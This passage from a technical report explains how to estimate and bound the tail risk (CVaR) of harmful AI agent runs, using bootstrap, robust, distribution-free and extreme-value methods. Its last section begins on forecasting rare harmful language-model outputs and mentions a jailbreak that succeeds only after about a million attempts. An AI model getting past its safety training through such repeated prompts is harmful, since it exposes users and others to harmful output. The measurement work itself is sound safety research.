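| 3 | 5% | 9% | 11% | 21% |
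| 2.5 | 6% | 14% | 13% | 31% |
| 2.1 | 7% | 32% | 15% | 71% |

The errors for CVaR grow quickly as the tail index falls toward 2. At 2 or below, the formula fails because the losses have infinite variance. CVaR still exists if the index is above 1, and the estimate approaches it as the sample grows, but a standard error can't be used to measure how fast. Capping losses makes the variance finite again, but this helps little if the cap is far above every loss in the sample, because rare losses near the cap then determine most of the variance.

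The relative errors for the thousand-run agent are much larger than those in the row for a tail index of 3. A more general large-sample formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the excesses over VaR by α√n, where n is the number of runs. For CVaR95 this gives $32,200 / (0.05 × √1,000), or about $20,400, which is 67% of the estimate. For CVaR99 it gives about $100,500, or 69%. A tester who assumed a tail index of 3 because it is typical of stock returns would report a standard error of 9% for CVaR95, which is too small by a factor of seven.

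Even a correct standard error can give a misleading interval. The usual 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, would run from about −$10,000 to $71,000 for this agent's CVaR95, although a negative loss is impossible here. In a revised version of their paper, Danielsson and Zhou (2017) simulated samples of 1,000 observations with a tail index of 2.5. The standard error of CVaR99 was 31%, as the formula predicts for a tail count of ten, but the middle 99% of the estimates ran from 0.59 to 2.27 times the true value. A normal distribution with that standard error would give 0.20 to 1.80. They therefore advise reporting the actual bounds as well as the standard error.

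Dowd and Cotter (2007) give the same warning in *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, based on simulated samples of 250 to 2,000 observations. Estimates of extreme percentiles and tail averages approached a normal distribution slowly, even when the losses themselves were normal. They expect heavier tails to slow this further.

### Whether VaR's precision is worth having

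At the same level, the relative variance of CVaR is 2(a − 1)/(a − 2) times that of VaR, which is always more than twice as large. For the same relative precision, CVaR therefore needs four times as many runs as VaR when the index a is 3, and six times as many when it is 2.5. Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, also found that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than VaR to be equally accurate. According to Dowd and Cotter's summary of those simulations, the two measures had similar precision for moderate tails, but expected shortfall became much less precise as the tails got heavier.

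Danielsson and Zhou conclude that there is little reason to choose CVaR over VaR for most practical purposes, although they grant that CVaR is harder to manipulate. In a heavy tail with tail index a, CVaR is approximately VaR times a/(a − 1), so someone who needs CVaR could estimate VaR and multiply. When a is 3, the multiplier is 1.5.

That advice may suit stock returns, but it fails on the thousand-run data. VaR95 is $0, so no multiplier can turn it into the CVaR95 of $30,500. VaR99 is $10,000, so the shortcut gives $15,000 instead of the CVaR99 of $145,000. About 95% of repeated tests would give a VaR95 of exactly $0, but it is this stable because it leaves out all the harm. The extra error in CVaR comes from the large losses it is meant to measure. The sensible response is to collect more runs or use a larger tail fraction, provided the fraction stays below the harm rate.

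### The bootstrap

The bootstrap, which SHARP used for its intervals, doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. The tester draws 1,000 runs from the sample, putting each back before drawing the next, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. The tester repeats this many times, calculates the CVaR of each resample, and takes the middle 95% of those values as the interval.

For the thousand-run agent, the resamples differ mostly in how many copies of the million-dollar run they contain. A resample omits that run with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. The rest of the earlier table also applies, because drawing from the sample is the same as drawing from a distribution with the same probabilities. The 95% interval for CVaR95 is roughly $5,000 to $76,000.

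No bootstrap resample can contain a loss above the largest one observed, so even an interval this wide can be too low. Suppose the agent also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $10,000,000 loss. The true CVaR95 is then $130,500, far above the top of the interval. A test of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the bootstrap assigns it zero probability.

The bootstrap does worst when the original sample happens to miss the rare, very large losses. If the table gives the true probabilities, 37% of tests contain no million-dollar run. With the other losses as in the table, the interval is then about $4,000 to $19,000, entirely below the true $30,500. A nominal 95% interval would therefore miss the true value in about a third of all tests. Increasing the number of resamples from 10,000 to a million wouldn't help, because resampling can't produce a loss that isn't in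 the original sample.

The bootstrap may also understate the upper end of the interval in Danielsson and Zhou's results for US stocks. With 300 daily returns, the tail contains only three observations, so the bootstrap has very little tail data to resample. The average bootstrap interval for CVaR99 ran from 0.63 to 1.28 times the estimate. In their simulations with the same number of observations, the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.82 times the true value for a tail index of 5, and from 0.42 to 3.42 times for an index of 2.5. The average index they estimated for the stocks was 3.31, so a realistic upper end would probably be well above 1.28. The comparison is loose, since the bootstrap figures are averages over many stocks and come from resampling blocks of consecutive days. At 300 observations, the bootstrap also made CVaR99 look more precise than VaR99, the reverse of what the simulations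 found.

The bootstrap works better when the tail contains many outcomes and no single one dominates. SHARP's intervals, for example, were based on about 45 prompts in the tail, with scores on a limited scale. A tester can check whether one outcome dominates by recalculating CVaR without the worst run. If CVaR falls by two-thirds, as it does here, a bootstrap interval is not very reliable, and the tester needs a method that allows for unseen losses up to the cap.

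### Robust estimation and the outcomes it discounts

Robust estimators are designed to keep a few extreme observations from ruining an estimate. The plug-in estimate lacks this protection, since a single loss of t times the tail count pushes it to t or higher, whatever the losses in the other runs. *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk* (Bartl and Eckstein, 2026) addresses this by comparing the estimate from the full sample with estimates from smaller parts of it.

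The tester calculates the plug-in estimate from all the data. The tester then splits the data into separate blocks, for example of 250 observations, and calculates CVaR within each block. Two percentiles of the block results, such as the 50th and the 60th, form a permitted range. The tester keeps the plug-in estimate if it lies within this range and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end.

Bartl and Eckstein tested this on a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy-tailed losses, with a tail index of 2.2 and a true CVaR90 of about 5.2. They simulated a million samples of 3,250 observations each. In 13,637 of these samples, the plug-in estimate was off by more than 1, compared with 1,568 for the robust estimate. The largest plug-in estimate was 99 and the largest robust estimate was 7.8. They also altered three of the 3,250 observations, mostly by making them much larger. This heavily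 distorted the plug-in estimates but hardly affected the robust ones.

They prove that the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the sample grows, even for heavy tails, as long as the variance is finite and the percentiles near VaR rise without jumps. For the plug-in estimate under a Pareto distribution, the chance falls only as a power of the sample size. With the constants in their proof, however, the guarantee needs at least about 100,000 observations for a tail fraction of 5%, although they expect that better constants are possible. They say that methods which assume nothing about the tail's shape "must fail" when a sample has around three observations in the tail.

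*Nonparametric versus parametric expected shortfall* finds that fitting a distribution by maximum likelihood gives the lowest variance in large samples, but also causes unusually large gains to raise the estimated risk. An AI agent could therefore look more dangerous because one run went extremely well.

The more serious objection to robust estimation is that it discounts the outcomes a tail figure is supposed to measure. If we split the thousand-run data into four blocks of 250, with the ordinary losses spread about evenly, three blocks have a CVaR95 of about $10,500, and the block with the million-dollar run has one of about $90,500. The 50th and 60th percentiles of these four results are both $10,500, so the method reduces the full estimate from $30,500 to $10,500, the same figure a tester would get by deleting the worst run.

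Collecting more blocks of the same size wouldn't fix this. A block of 250 runs has a 78% chance of containing no million-dollar loss, so the 60th percentile would still come from a block without one, and the estimate would settle at about $17,000. Bartl and Eckstein's theorem avoids the problem by requiring larger blocks for greater accuracy. They also warn that the median of the block estimates is often too low because those estimates are skewed. In their setting, an extreme observation usually makes the sample look worse than the distribution by chance, but in a safety test it may be the only evidence of a failure that will happen again in deployment.

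Robust estimates are still useful for finding errors in the data. If an AI judge scores a harmless run as a million-dollar loss, the plug-in estimate rises as much as it would for a real loss of that size. The tester can see from the gap between $30,500 and $10,500 that a few runs determine the result. A financial analyst may have no way to tell whether an extreme return was a fluke, but a tester can check the log of the million-dollar run to see what the agent did. If the damage was real, the run belongs in the estimate at its full weight.

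## Setting an upper limit at a stated confidence

A regulator deciding whether to approve the thousand-run agent can't rely on an estimate of $30,500 if such estimates fall below the true CVaR95 in more than half of tests. The usual remedy is to add a margin and call the result conservative. For example, the Basel II banking rules multiplied VaR by 3, and *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* recommends a factor of 2 for VaR and CVaR when the estimate's precision can't be determined.

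A fixed multiplier does not account for the amount of evidence. The same paper reports limits calculated from confidence intervals for two bank stocks and an index fund. With 293 daily returns, the limits for CVaR95 were 57% to 66% above the plain estimates, and with 6,260 returns they were only 12% to 17% above. Doubling the estimate is more than enough in both cases. For the thousand-run agent, doubling gives a limit of $61,000, which the harm from a single unseen kind of failure could easily exceed. For an agent that did no harm in its test, doubling gives a limit of zero.

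"Conservative" is more useful if it means that the figure comes from a rule with a known failure rate. An upper limit at 95% confidence is calculated so that, whatever the loss distribution, it equals or exceeds the true CVaR in at least 95% of tests. This 95% is separate from the one in CVaR95, and a tester can also set a 95% limit on CVaR99. The rules below need independent runs, and nearly all of the rules also need a cap, which is $10,000,000 for this agent.

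### Brown's bound and the confidence band

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, bounded the chance that the plug-in estimate is too low by a given amount. For losses between zero and a cap b, the chance that it falls short by e or more is at most

3 × exp( −αne² / (5b²) )

To turn this into a limit, the tester sets the chance to 5%, solves for e and adds e to the estimate. For the thousand-run agent, e is 0.64 times the cap, so the limit on CVaR95 is $6.43 million. Brown's proof requires a loss distribution without ties, but a tester can remove them by adding a random fraction of a cent to every loss.

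Thomas and Learned-Miller published a different bound in 2019, which has three steps.

The first step is to draw a band around the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the share of runs at or below each loss. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, implies that with confidence 1 − δ the true share is nowhere more than ε below the share in the sample, where

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

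With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, ε is 3.87 percentage points. In the test, 96% of runs were harmless, so the true share could be as low as 92.13%.

The second step is to find the worst distribution inside the band. This distribution moves 3.87% of the probability from the harmless runs to the cap. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, call this kind of worst case a conservative completion.

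The last step is to calculate the CVaR of that distribution. Its worst 5% consists of 3.87% at $10,000,000, 0.1% at $1,000,000, 0.4% at $100,000 and 0.63% at $10,000. The CVaR is the average over that 5%, $7.77 million, which is about 255 times the point estimate.

If ε is as large as the tail fraction, the whole tail sits at the cap and the test has taught the tester nothing. That happens whenever

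n ≤ ln(1/δ) / (2α²)

At 95% confidence, a tester needs 600 runs before the limit on CVaR95 drops below the cap, and about 15,000 runs for CVaR99. The margin in Brown's bound falls below the cap after about 410 runs for CVaR95 and 2,050 for CVaR99, because it grows with 1/√α instead of 1/α as the tail fraction α shrinks. Neither bound is always better.

The published version of the 2019 paper claimed that the upper limit doesn't depend on the cap. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this, stating that the limit depends on the cap but not on the smallest possible loss. Repeating the mistake would be serious here, because $7.74 million of the $7.77 million limit comes from probability placed at the cap.

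*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) improves on Brown's margin. It proves a version in which the unknown CVaR replaces the cap in the main term, so the margin shrinks when the tail is mild. The CVaR then appears on both sides of the inequality, but solving for it gives a limit of about $3.0 million for the thousand-run agent.

### One threshold at a time

The band in the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound has the same width everywhere, so it allows a 3.87% chance of a loss above $1,000,000 even though none of the 1,000 runs had one. If the chance really were 3.87%, at least one of the runs would almost certainly have had such a loss.

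A simpler method sets a separate upper limit on the chance of exceeding each of a few thresholds. Suppose the tester chose $0, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1,000,000 before the test. For each threshold, the tester counts the runs above it and calculates an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit. This is the probability of exceeding the threshold at which a count that low or lower would occur in only 1% of tests. Each limit fails in at most 1% of tests, so all five hold together in at least 95%.

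The limits then have to be combined into a CVaR. When losses are never negative,

CVaR = (1/α) × the area under min( P(L > t), α ) for t from zero to the cap

P(L > t) can't rise as t increases, so the limit at each threshold applies to the whole range up to the next one. Each range contributes its width times the smaller of the limit and 0.05, divided by 0.05.

| Threshold | Runs above it | 99% limit on the probability | Range covered | Contribution to the CVaR95 limit |
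|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40 | 5.7%, counted as 5% | up to $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | 15 | 2.66% | $1,000 to $10,000 | $4,800 |
| $10,000 | 5 | 1.31% | $10,000 to $100,000 | $23,500 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 0.66% | $100,000 to $1,000,000 | $119,200 |
| $1,000,000 | 0 | 0.46% | $1,000,000 to $10,000,000 | $827,000 |

The total is about $975,000, an eighth of the Thomas and Learned-Miller limit from the same data. About 85% of it comes from the last row, which covers the range between the largest observed loss and the cap and has no observations. Raising the cap to $100 million therefore raises the limit to about $9.2 million. The same five probabilities give a limit of $4.83 million for CVaR99, while the older band gives only the cap.

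The tester can get a lower limit by allotting more of the permitted 5% to the threshold that matters most. Allowing a 4% chance of error at $1,000,000 and 0.25% at each of the other thresholds lowers the CVaR95 limit to about $760,000. The limit is valid only if the tester chooses both the thresholds and the split before seeing the losses. *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* warns against picking the smallest of several valid limits, because the smallest falls below the true value more often than any single one of them.

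### Bands that are narrow in the tail

Five thresholds are convenient when losses fall into a few classes. For losses that can take any value, *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses bands that are narrower towards the extremes, based on a statistic by Berk and Jones. In a sample of 1,000, the share of the true distribution below the largest observation varies much less between samples than the share below the middle one, and the exact distribution of each share is known. A Berk–Jones band uses this to set a limit at every observation with the same chance of error, whereas the older band has the same width throughout. The paper also proposes a truncated version that ignores observations too small to affect the tail, which makes the rest of the band tighter.

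They tested the bands on a program that labels objects in photographs, with losses between 0 and 1 and a tail fraction of 10%. An equal-width band guaranteed only that CVaR was at most 0.971. The Berk–Jones band lowered that limit to 0.453, and the truncated version lowered it to 0.419. The programs chosen with these two bands had an actual CVaR of about 0.21.

A single band gives limits for every measure built from percentiles. A developer can use it to report limits for the mean, VaR95, CVaR95 and CVaR99 that all hold together with 95% confidence, even if an auditor picks the measure afterwards. The method also works when a developer tests ten versions of a system and releases the one with the lowest limit, but each limit then needs a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

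### A limit on the mean can serve as a limit on CVaR

If losses are never negative, CVaR is at most the mean loss divided by the tail fraction, and the two are equal when harm is rarer than that fraction. A tester can therefore set an upper limit on the mean and multiply it by 20 to get an upper limit on CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes. For an agent that is usually harmless, this step makes the limit little or no looser.

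This is useful because statisticians recently settled an old question about means. In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a test that leads to a limit on the mean of a bounded quantity, but could not prove that it always works. Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026, according to Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*. The procedure is short:

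1. Add one imaginary run with a loss at the cap.
2. Give the 1,001 runs random weights that add up to one, with every possible set of weights equally likely, and take the weighted average of the losses.
3. Repeat with new weights many times. The 95th percentile of the averages is the limit.

For the thousand-run agent, the mean loss is at most about $31,500, so CVaR95 is at most about $630,000. Most of this limit comes from the imaginary run, which represents the failures that the test could have missed.

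*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides software that calculates the limit without simulation when losses take a few known values. It also compares two-sided intervals for a mean, using small samples from distributions with three possible values. Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those that contained the true mean at least as often as their stated confidence in every case. The textbook interval based on Student's t, with 30 observations and a nominal confidence of 95%, contained the true mean only 31% of the time for the worst distribution. The same kind of normal approximation would give a limit of about $64,000 for this agent's CVaR95.

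| Method | Limit on CVaR95 | Limit on CVaR99 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, for comparison | $30,500 | $145,000 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | $7.77 million | $10 million (the cap) |
| Brown | $6.43 million | $10 million (the cap) |
| Five thresholds, 99% each | $975,000 | $4.83 million |
| Gaffke's limit on the mean, divided by the tail fraction | $630,000 | $3.15 million |

Better statistical methods would probably help little. Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's interval can be improved, but they find that the improvements make no substantial difference in typical use. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) shows that no valid bound that ranks samples in the same order from best to worst is lower than Gaffke's.

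### When the test finds no harm

Suppose a second agent does no harm in 1,000 runs. The plug-in estimate of its CVaR is zero at every level, and so is the estimate's standard error. The bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero, because every resample contains only harmless runs.

If the agent does harm with probability p on each run, it completes 1,000 runs without harm with probability (1 − p)^1,000. This is 5% when p is 0.3%, so after a test with no failures, the harm rate is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of runs. In the worst case, each failure costs $10 million. The worst 5% of runs then consists of the 0.3% of all runs that lose $10 million and another 4.7% that lose nothing, so CVaR95 is about $600,000 and CVaR99 is about $3 million.

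No valid method can give a smaller upper limit after a clean test. An agent with slightly less than a 0.3% chance of a $10,000,000 loss has a CVaR95 of almost $600,000 and causes no harm in slightly more than 5% of tests. A rule that reported an upper limit of $500,000 after a clean test would therefore be wrong about this agent more than 5% of the time. Learned-Miller and Thomas use the same reasoning for a fair coin that gives 0 or 1. Four flips all give 0 with probability 6.25%, so a 95% upper limit on the mean must then be at least 0.5.

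The clean agent's limit of $600,000 is close to the thousand-run agent's $630,000, although the thousand-run agent did $1,525,000 of damage in its test. Both limits mostly reflect losses near the cap that 1,000 runs could miss.

Zhu and Duchi (2026) point out in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that limits based on betting, an alternative to Gaffke's method, remain valid when runs depend on earlier ones, as long as each run has the same expected loss given what came before. After a clean test, the betting limit equals Gaffke's. An agent that carries memory from one run to the next might meet this condition on expected loss, but one that learns to do more harm over time would not.

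### Why there has to be a cap

If any agent is given an additional one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of M dollars, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the change 99.9% of the time, so the tester will almost always report the same limit as before. But as long as the total chance of harm stays below 5%, CVaR95 rises by M/50,000, which is $20 million if M is a trillion dollars. For any finite limit the tester reports, a large enough M makes the true CVaR95 exceed it.

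Bahadur and Savage proved the general result in 1956. Zhu and Duchi restate it in terms of tests of whether the mean is below some value. Without restrictions on the distribution, such a test is no better at detecting a safe system than a random guess with the same error rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the theorem to explain why methods that make no other assumptions about a distribution need bounded outcomes. The theorem also applies to CVaR, because CVaR is never less than the mean, so an upper limit on CVaR would also be an upper limit on the mean.

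Zhu and Duchi show that a valid lower limit on the mean needs only a known smallest value, which for harm is usually zero. A tester can therefore establish that an agent does at least a certain amount of harm on average without knowing how bad the harm could get. An upper limit on the average requires a cap on the harm or some substitute.

One substitute is to assume a light tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives limits for losses whose extremes become rare at least as quickly as those of a normal distribution. The constants in those limits depend on how densely losses are packed around VaR, which the tester doesn't know. The thousand-run agent has no such density, because its VaR95 falls among 960 runs with the same loss. *Concentration of risk measures* (Bhat and Prashanth, 2019) covers more general unbounded losses by measuring how far probability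 has to move to turn the sample into the true distribution, but its limits also require an assumption about the tail.

For heavy tails, the usual assumption is a limit on a moment, such as the mean of the squared losses. Suppose the tester assumes that this is at most 10 billion, about ten times its value in the sample. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average excess over $1,000,000 to

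√( 10 billion × 0.0046 ) ≈ $6,800

where 0.0046 is the limit on the probability from the last row of the threshold table. Dividing by 0.05 gives about $136,000 in place of the $827,000 in that row, and the limit on CVaR95 falls to about $284,000 without any cap. But a 1-in-5,000 chance of a $10,000,000 loss already violates the assumption, and 82% of tests with 1,000 runs would contain no such loss. The data can't confirm an assumption of this kind. The same is true of the fitted models that analysts use to extend a tail beyond the sample.

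A cap is easier to defend because it doesn't have to be estimated from the data. For example, an engineer can inspect a payment limit, and an auditor can try to get around it.

### What makes the limit tighter and what only hides the uncertainty

The $630,000 limit is 20 times the estimate, which a developer might reasonably find too loose to use. Even a clean test of 1,000 runs can't support a limit below about $600,000, so the method isn't the cause. A small tail fraction α also unavoidably requires more runs. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, estimating CVaR to a given precision takes 1/α times as many runs as estimating the mean. The worst case is a yes-or-no harm that is rarer than the tail fraction, because any error in its estimated probability is then 20 times as large in CVaR95.

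After a test with no harm, the upper limit is roughly three times the cap divided by the tail count, so doubling the number of runs halves the limit. Lowering it to $30,500 would take about 20,000 runs without any harm.

Lowering the cap often costs less than running more tests. If software outside the model reliably prevents any run from costing more than $1,000,000, Gaffke's limit for the thousand-run agent falls from $630,000 to about $105,000 with no new tests. A developer who finds the limit too high might therefore reduce it more with a payment limit than with another month of testing, and the payment limit also makes the agent safer.

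Testers can also choose more informative runs. Bourigault and colleagues note that language-model agents seldom reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes, but that some simulators can restart from a chosen state. If failures above $1,000,000 can happen only after the agent opens the payment system, a tester could start many runs there. The tester would still have to weight the result by how often the agent opens the payment system in ordinary use, and set a separate upper limit on that probability.

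Lowering the confidence level reduces the limit less than people may expect. For the clean agent, going from 95% to 50% reduces the limit from $600,000 to about $139,000, and going up to 99.9% raises it to about $1.4 million. A developer may publish the 50% figure as long as the report states the confidence level, so that readers know the rule can fail in half of all tests.

Some other methods lower the limit without reducing the uncertainty. One is to use the largest observed loss as the cap. In the thousand-run example, this gives the same $105,000 as a real payment limit of $1,000,000, but the next run could cost ten times as much. Another is to pick the best of ten versions without adjusting the error rate. If the chosen version had a clean test, the adjusted limit is about $1.06 million instead of $600,000.

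Counting repeated runs as independent can distort the limit even more. If the 1,000 clean runs are ten identical repeats of each of 100 scenarios, the limit on CVaR95 is $5.9 million.

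## Estimating harms rarer than any in the sample

The $630,000 upper limit for the thousand-run agent allows for unseen losses by assuming that they are about as common and as large as they could be given the test results. An operator setting a reserve may prefer an estimate of how common they are, but can't get one by counting because the test produced none. The operator can instead extrapolate, which assumes that the largest losses continue the pattern of the merely large ones, or test in a way that makes the harm happen more often and then correct for the difference.

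### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its most useful result here, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the excesses over a high threshold u. For nearly every distribution in common use, these excesses come close to a single family of curves as the threshold rises, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution:

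P(L − u > y, given that L > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ, in dollars, sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss, and if it is zero, the curve is exponential. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy with a tail index of 1/ξ, so the index of 3 typical of stock returns corresponds to a ξ of one-third. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more, and the mean and CVaR are infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

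In the peaks-over-threshold method, the tester picks a threshold, finds the shape and scale that make the observed excesses most probable, and calculates VaR and CVaR from the fitted curve. Write s for the share of runs above the threshold divided by the tail fraction α. Setting the fitted probability of exceeding x equal to α and solving for x gives

VaR = u + (σ/ξ) × (s^ξ − 1)

The excesses over VaR follow the same kind of curve with the same shape, but with the larger scale σ + ξ(VaR − u). The mean of a generalized Pareto distribution is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so

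CVaR = VaR + (σ + ξ(VaR − u)) / (1 − ξ)

*Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) gives equivalent formulas, which apply when the shape parameter is below 1 and the threshold is below VaR.

The thousand-run data contain only four sizes of loss, too few to fit a smooth curve. Suppose instead that a third agent's losses can take any value, 20 of its 1,000 runs cost more than $1,000, and the fitted scale is $20,000. The tester wants the average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 runs, but the sample contains only one such run. In this case, s is 0.02 / 0.001 = 20.

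| Shape | VaR99.9 | CVaR99.9 | CVaR99.9 with losses capped at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $83,000 | $129,000 | $129,000 |
| 0.5 | $140,000 | $319,000 | $316,000 |
| 0.8 | $251,000 | $1.35 million | $0.90 million |
| 0.95 | $342,000 | $7.2 million | $1.45 million |
| 1.2 | $591,000 | infinite | $2.76 million |

When the shape parameter ξ increases from 0.5 to 0.95, VaR rises by a factor of 2.4 and CVaR by a factor of 23. Most of the difference arises because the CVaR formula divides by 1 − ξ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

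Twenty excesses are too few to distinguish these rows. In large samples, the standard error of the shape estimate is (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses, which is about 0.34 when the shape is 0.5 and k is 20. The usual 95% interval then runs from −0.16 to 1.16, which includes both tails with a maximum and tails with an infinite mean. Even if the true shape is 0.5, about 7% of such tests would give an estimate of 1 or more, and so an infinite CVaR. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either way would require about 900 excesses, or 45,000 runs of this agent. The scale estimate also has a standard error of about 40%, but the two errors partly offset each other because samples that give a high shape tend to give a low scale.

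The plug-in estimate is worse than one from a fitted tail. It would report the single worst run as the CVaR, and in heavy tails it improves slowly as runs are added. Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2024) prove in *A unified theory of extreme Expected Shortfall inference* that its error shrinks more slowly than the usual square-root rate once the shape reaches 0.5. At a shape of 0.8, halving the error takes 32 times as many runs, compared with four times at the usual rate. Estimates from a fitted tail keep the square-root rate for any shape below 1. The textbook intervals around these estimates were often inaccurate in realistic samples, so Daouia and colleagues developed corrected ones, which did reasonably well in simulations.

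*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that with N observations and a Pareto model, an analyst can't in general estimate CVaR reliably for tail fractions below some constant divided by N. A tester with 1,000 runs can perhaps say something about the worst 1 in 1,000, but an estimate extrapolated to the worst 1 in 1,000,000 would depend almost entirely on the assumed Pareto curve.

### Where the tail begins

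A high threshold leaves few excesses, so the fit is noisy. A lower one adds data but includes ordinary losses that may not follow the curve, which biases the estimate. Analysts commonly plot the estimated shape against the threshold and look for a flat stretch. Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that analysts usually look among the largest 1% to 5% of observations, and that some data sets have no flat stretch. Another common check is whether the average excess rises in a straight line with the threshold, as it does when the curve fits. Chen and Wang point out that this check fails if the mean is infinite, and analysts often want to find out whether it is.

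Troop and colleagues estimate how quickly the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, then use that rate to correct the bias in the fitted shape and scale. They also correct the error that remains in the CVaR formula because the real tail is only approximately generalized Pareto. The tester can then use a lower threshold, and so more data, without adding much bias.

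They simulated 1,000 samples from each of 15 heavy-tailed distributions and estimated the CVaR of the worst 0.2% of outcomes. With between 5,000 and 50,000 observations, the corrected method had a smaller typical error than either the plug-in estimate or the uncorrected fit, except in a few cases at 5,000. In most cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but for one distribution they did so only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 observations. The thresholds left between 4% and 20% of the sample in the tail on average, so even the smallest samples had around 200 excesses or more, and the method may not perform as well for an AI tester with only 20.

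### When the fitted mean is infinite

Analysts have found shapes of 1 or more in several kinds of loss that resemble the damage AI agents could do, so a shape this high does not necessarily mean the fit is wrong. The estimates that Chen and Wang collected, converted from tail indices, include shapes of 1.4 to 1.7 for cyber losses and about 1.5 for the sizes of detected frauds in firms. In data on banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures, six of eight business lines had a shape above 1, two of them significantly so. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines what such tails mean for a bank's risk management.

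The thousand-run data have the same pattern. Forty runs lost at least $1,000, and one lost $1,000,000. The loss a thousand times larger was only 40 times rarer, which corresponds to a shape of nearly 1.9. With a shape of 1, it would be a thousand times rarer. The sample mean of $1,525 doesn't contradict an infinite true mean, because every sample has a finite mean. When the true mean is infinite, the sample mean never settles and tends to keep growing as the tester adds runs.

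Infinite means also reverse the usual advice to pool risks. Suppose an operator's loss is always at least $1,000 and exceeds x thousand dollars with probability 1/x, which is a shape of 1. It has a 10% chance of losing more than $10,000. If two such operators with independent losses agree to split the total equally, each has an 11.5% chance of paying more than $10,000. Roughly 10 percentage points of that chance come from cases where either operator loses more than about $20,000, and the rest comes from cases where two moderate losses together exceed that amount.

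Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that pooling any number of independent Pareto losses with a shape of 1 or more raises the chance that a participant's payment exceeds any given amount above the minimum loss. The result also holds when a loss occurs only after a rare triggering event. Pooling makes each participant's payments smaller but more frequent, and with tails this heavy, the increase in frequency outweighs the decrease in size. This can't happen when the mean is finite, because a higher chance of exceeding every amount would raise the mean, which pooling leaves unchanged. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension to losses that follow different Pareto distributions. CVaR doesn't reflect the added risk because it is infinite with or without pooling.

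One objection to infinite-mean models is that no real loss is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, argue that a company can't lose more than its whole value, and that analysts should use this bound. Chen and Wang accept that the world's money is finite, but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that adding a bound "may give varying or even misleading results".

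The third agent's figures show both points. With the $10 million cap, CVaR99.9 is finite in every row of the table, and its values at shapes of 0.5 and 0.95 differ by a factor of less than five, down from 23. But the result depends on how the analyst applies the cap. At a shape of 1, counting every loss above $10 million as exactly $10 million gives $1.67 million, while leaving those losses out of the distribution gives $1.29 million. The first method suits a payment limit that stops a larger loss when it reaches the cap. For less abrupt bounds, *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) uses a logarithm to stretch the scale smoothly until the bound disappears, fits the tail on the stretched scale, and converts the answer back.

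The result also depends on the cap. For the thousand-run agent with a cap of $10 million, a power law drawn through the 40 runs at $1,000 or more and the one at $1,000,000 gives a CVaR95 of about $125,000, which is between the plug-in estimate of $30,500 and the distribution-free limit of $630,000. Raising the cap to $100 million increases the power-law estimate to $366,000. A reporter who uses such a fit should therefore show the figure for more than one plausible cap.

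Capping each operator's loss doesn't fully restore the case for pooling. If the two operators split their total loss, each is still more likely to exceed any given amount between the minimum loss and about half the cap, and less likely to exceed amounts above that. CVaR is finite again and is lower with pooling, but an operator whose reserve is well below the cap becomes more likely to exhaust that reserve.

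### Forecasting the worst prompts for a language model

A tester can measure the probability that a language model will give a harmful answer to a prompt, even when that probability is tiny. This gives the tester more to extrapolate from than a list of harmful and harmless outputs, because a prompt that gets a safe answer on one attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, that looks ineffective after thousands of attempts but works within a million.

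Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assign each test prompt the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behavior. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

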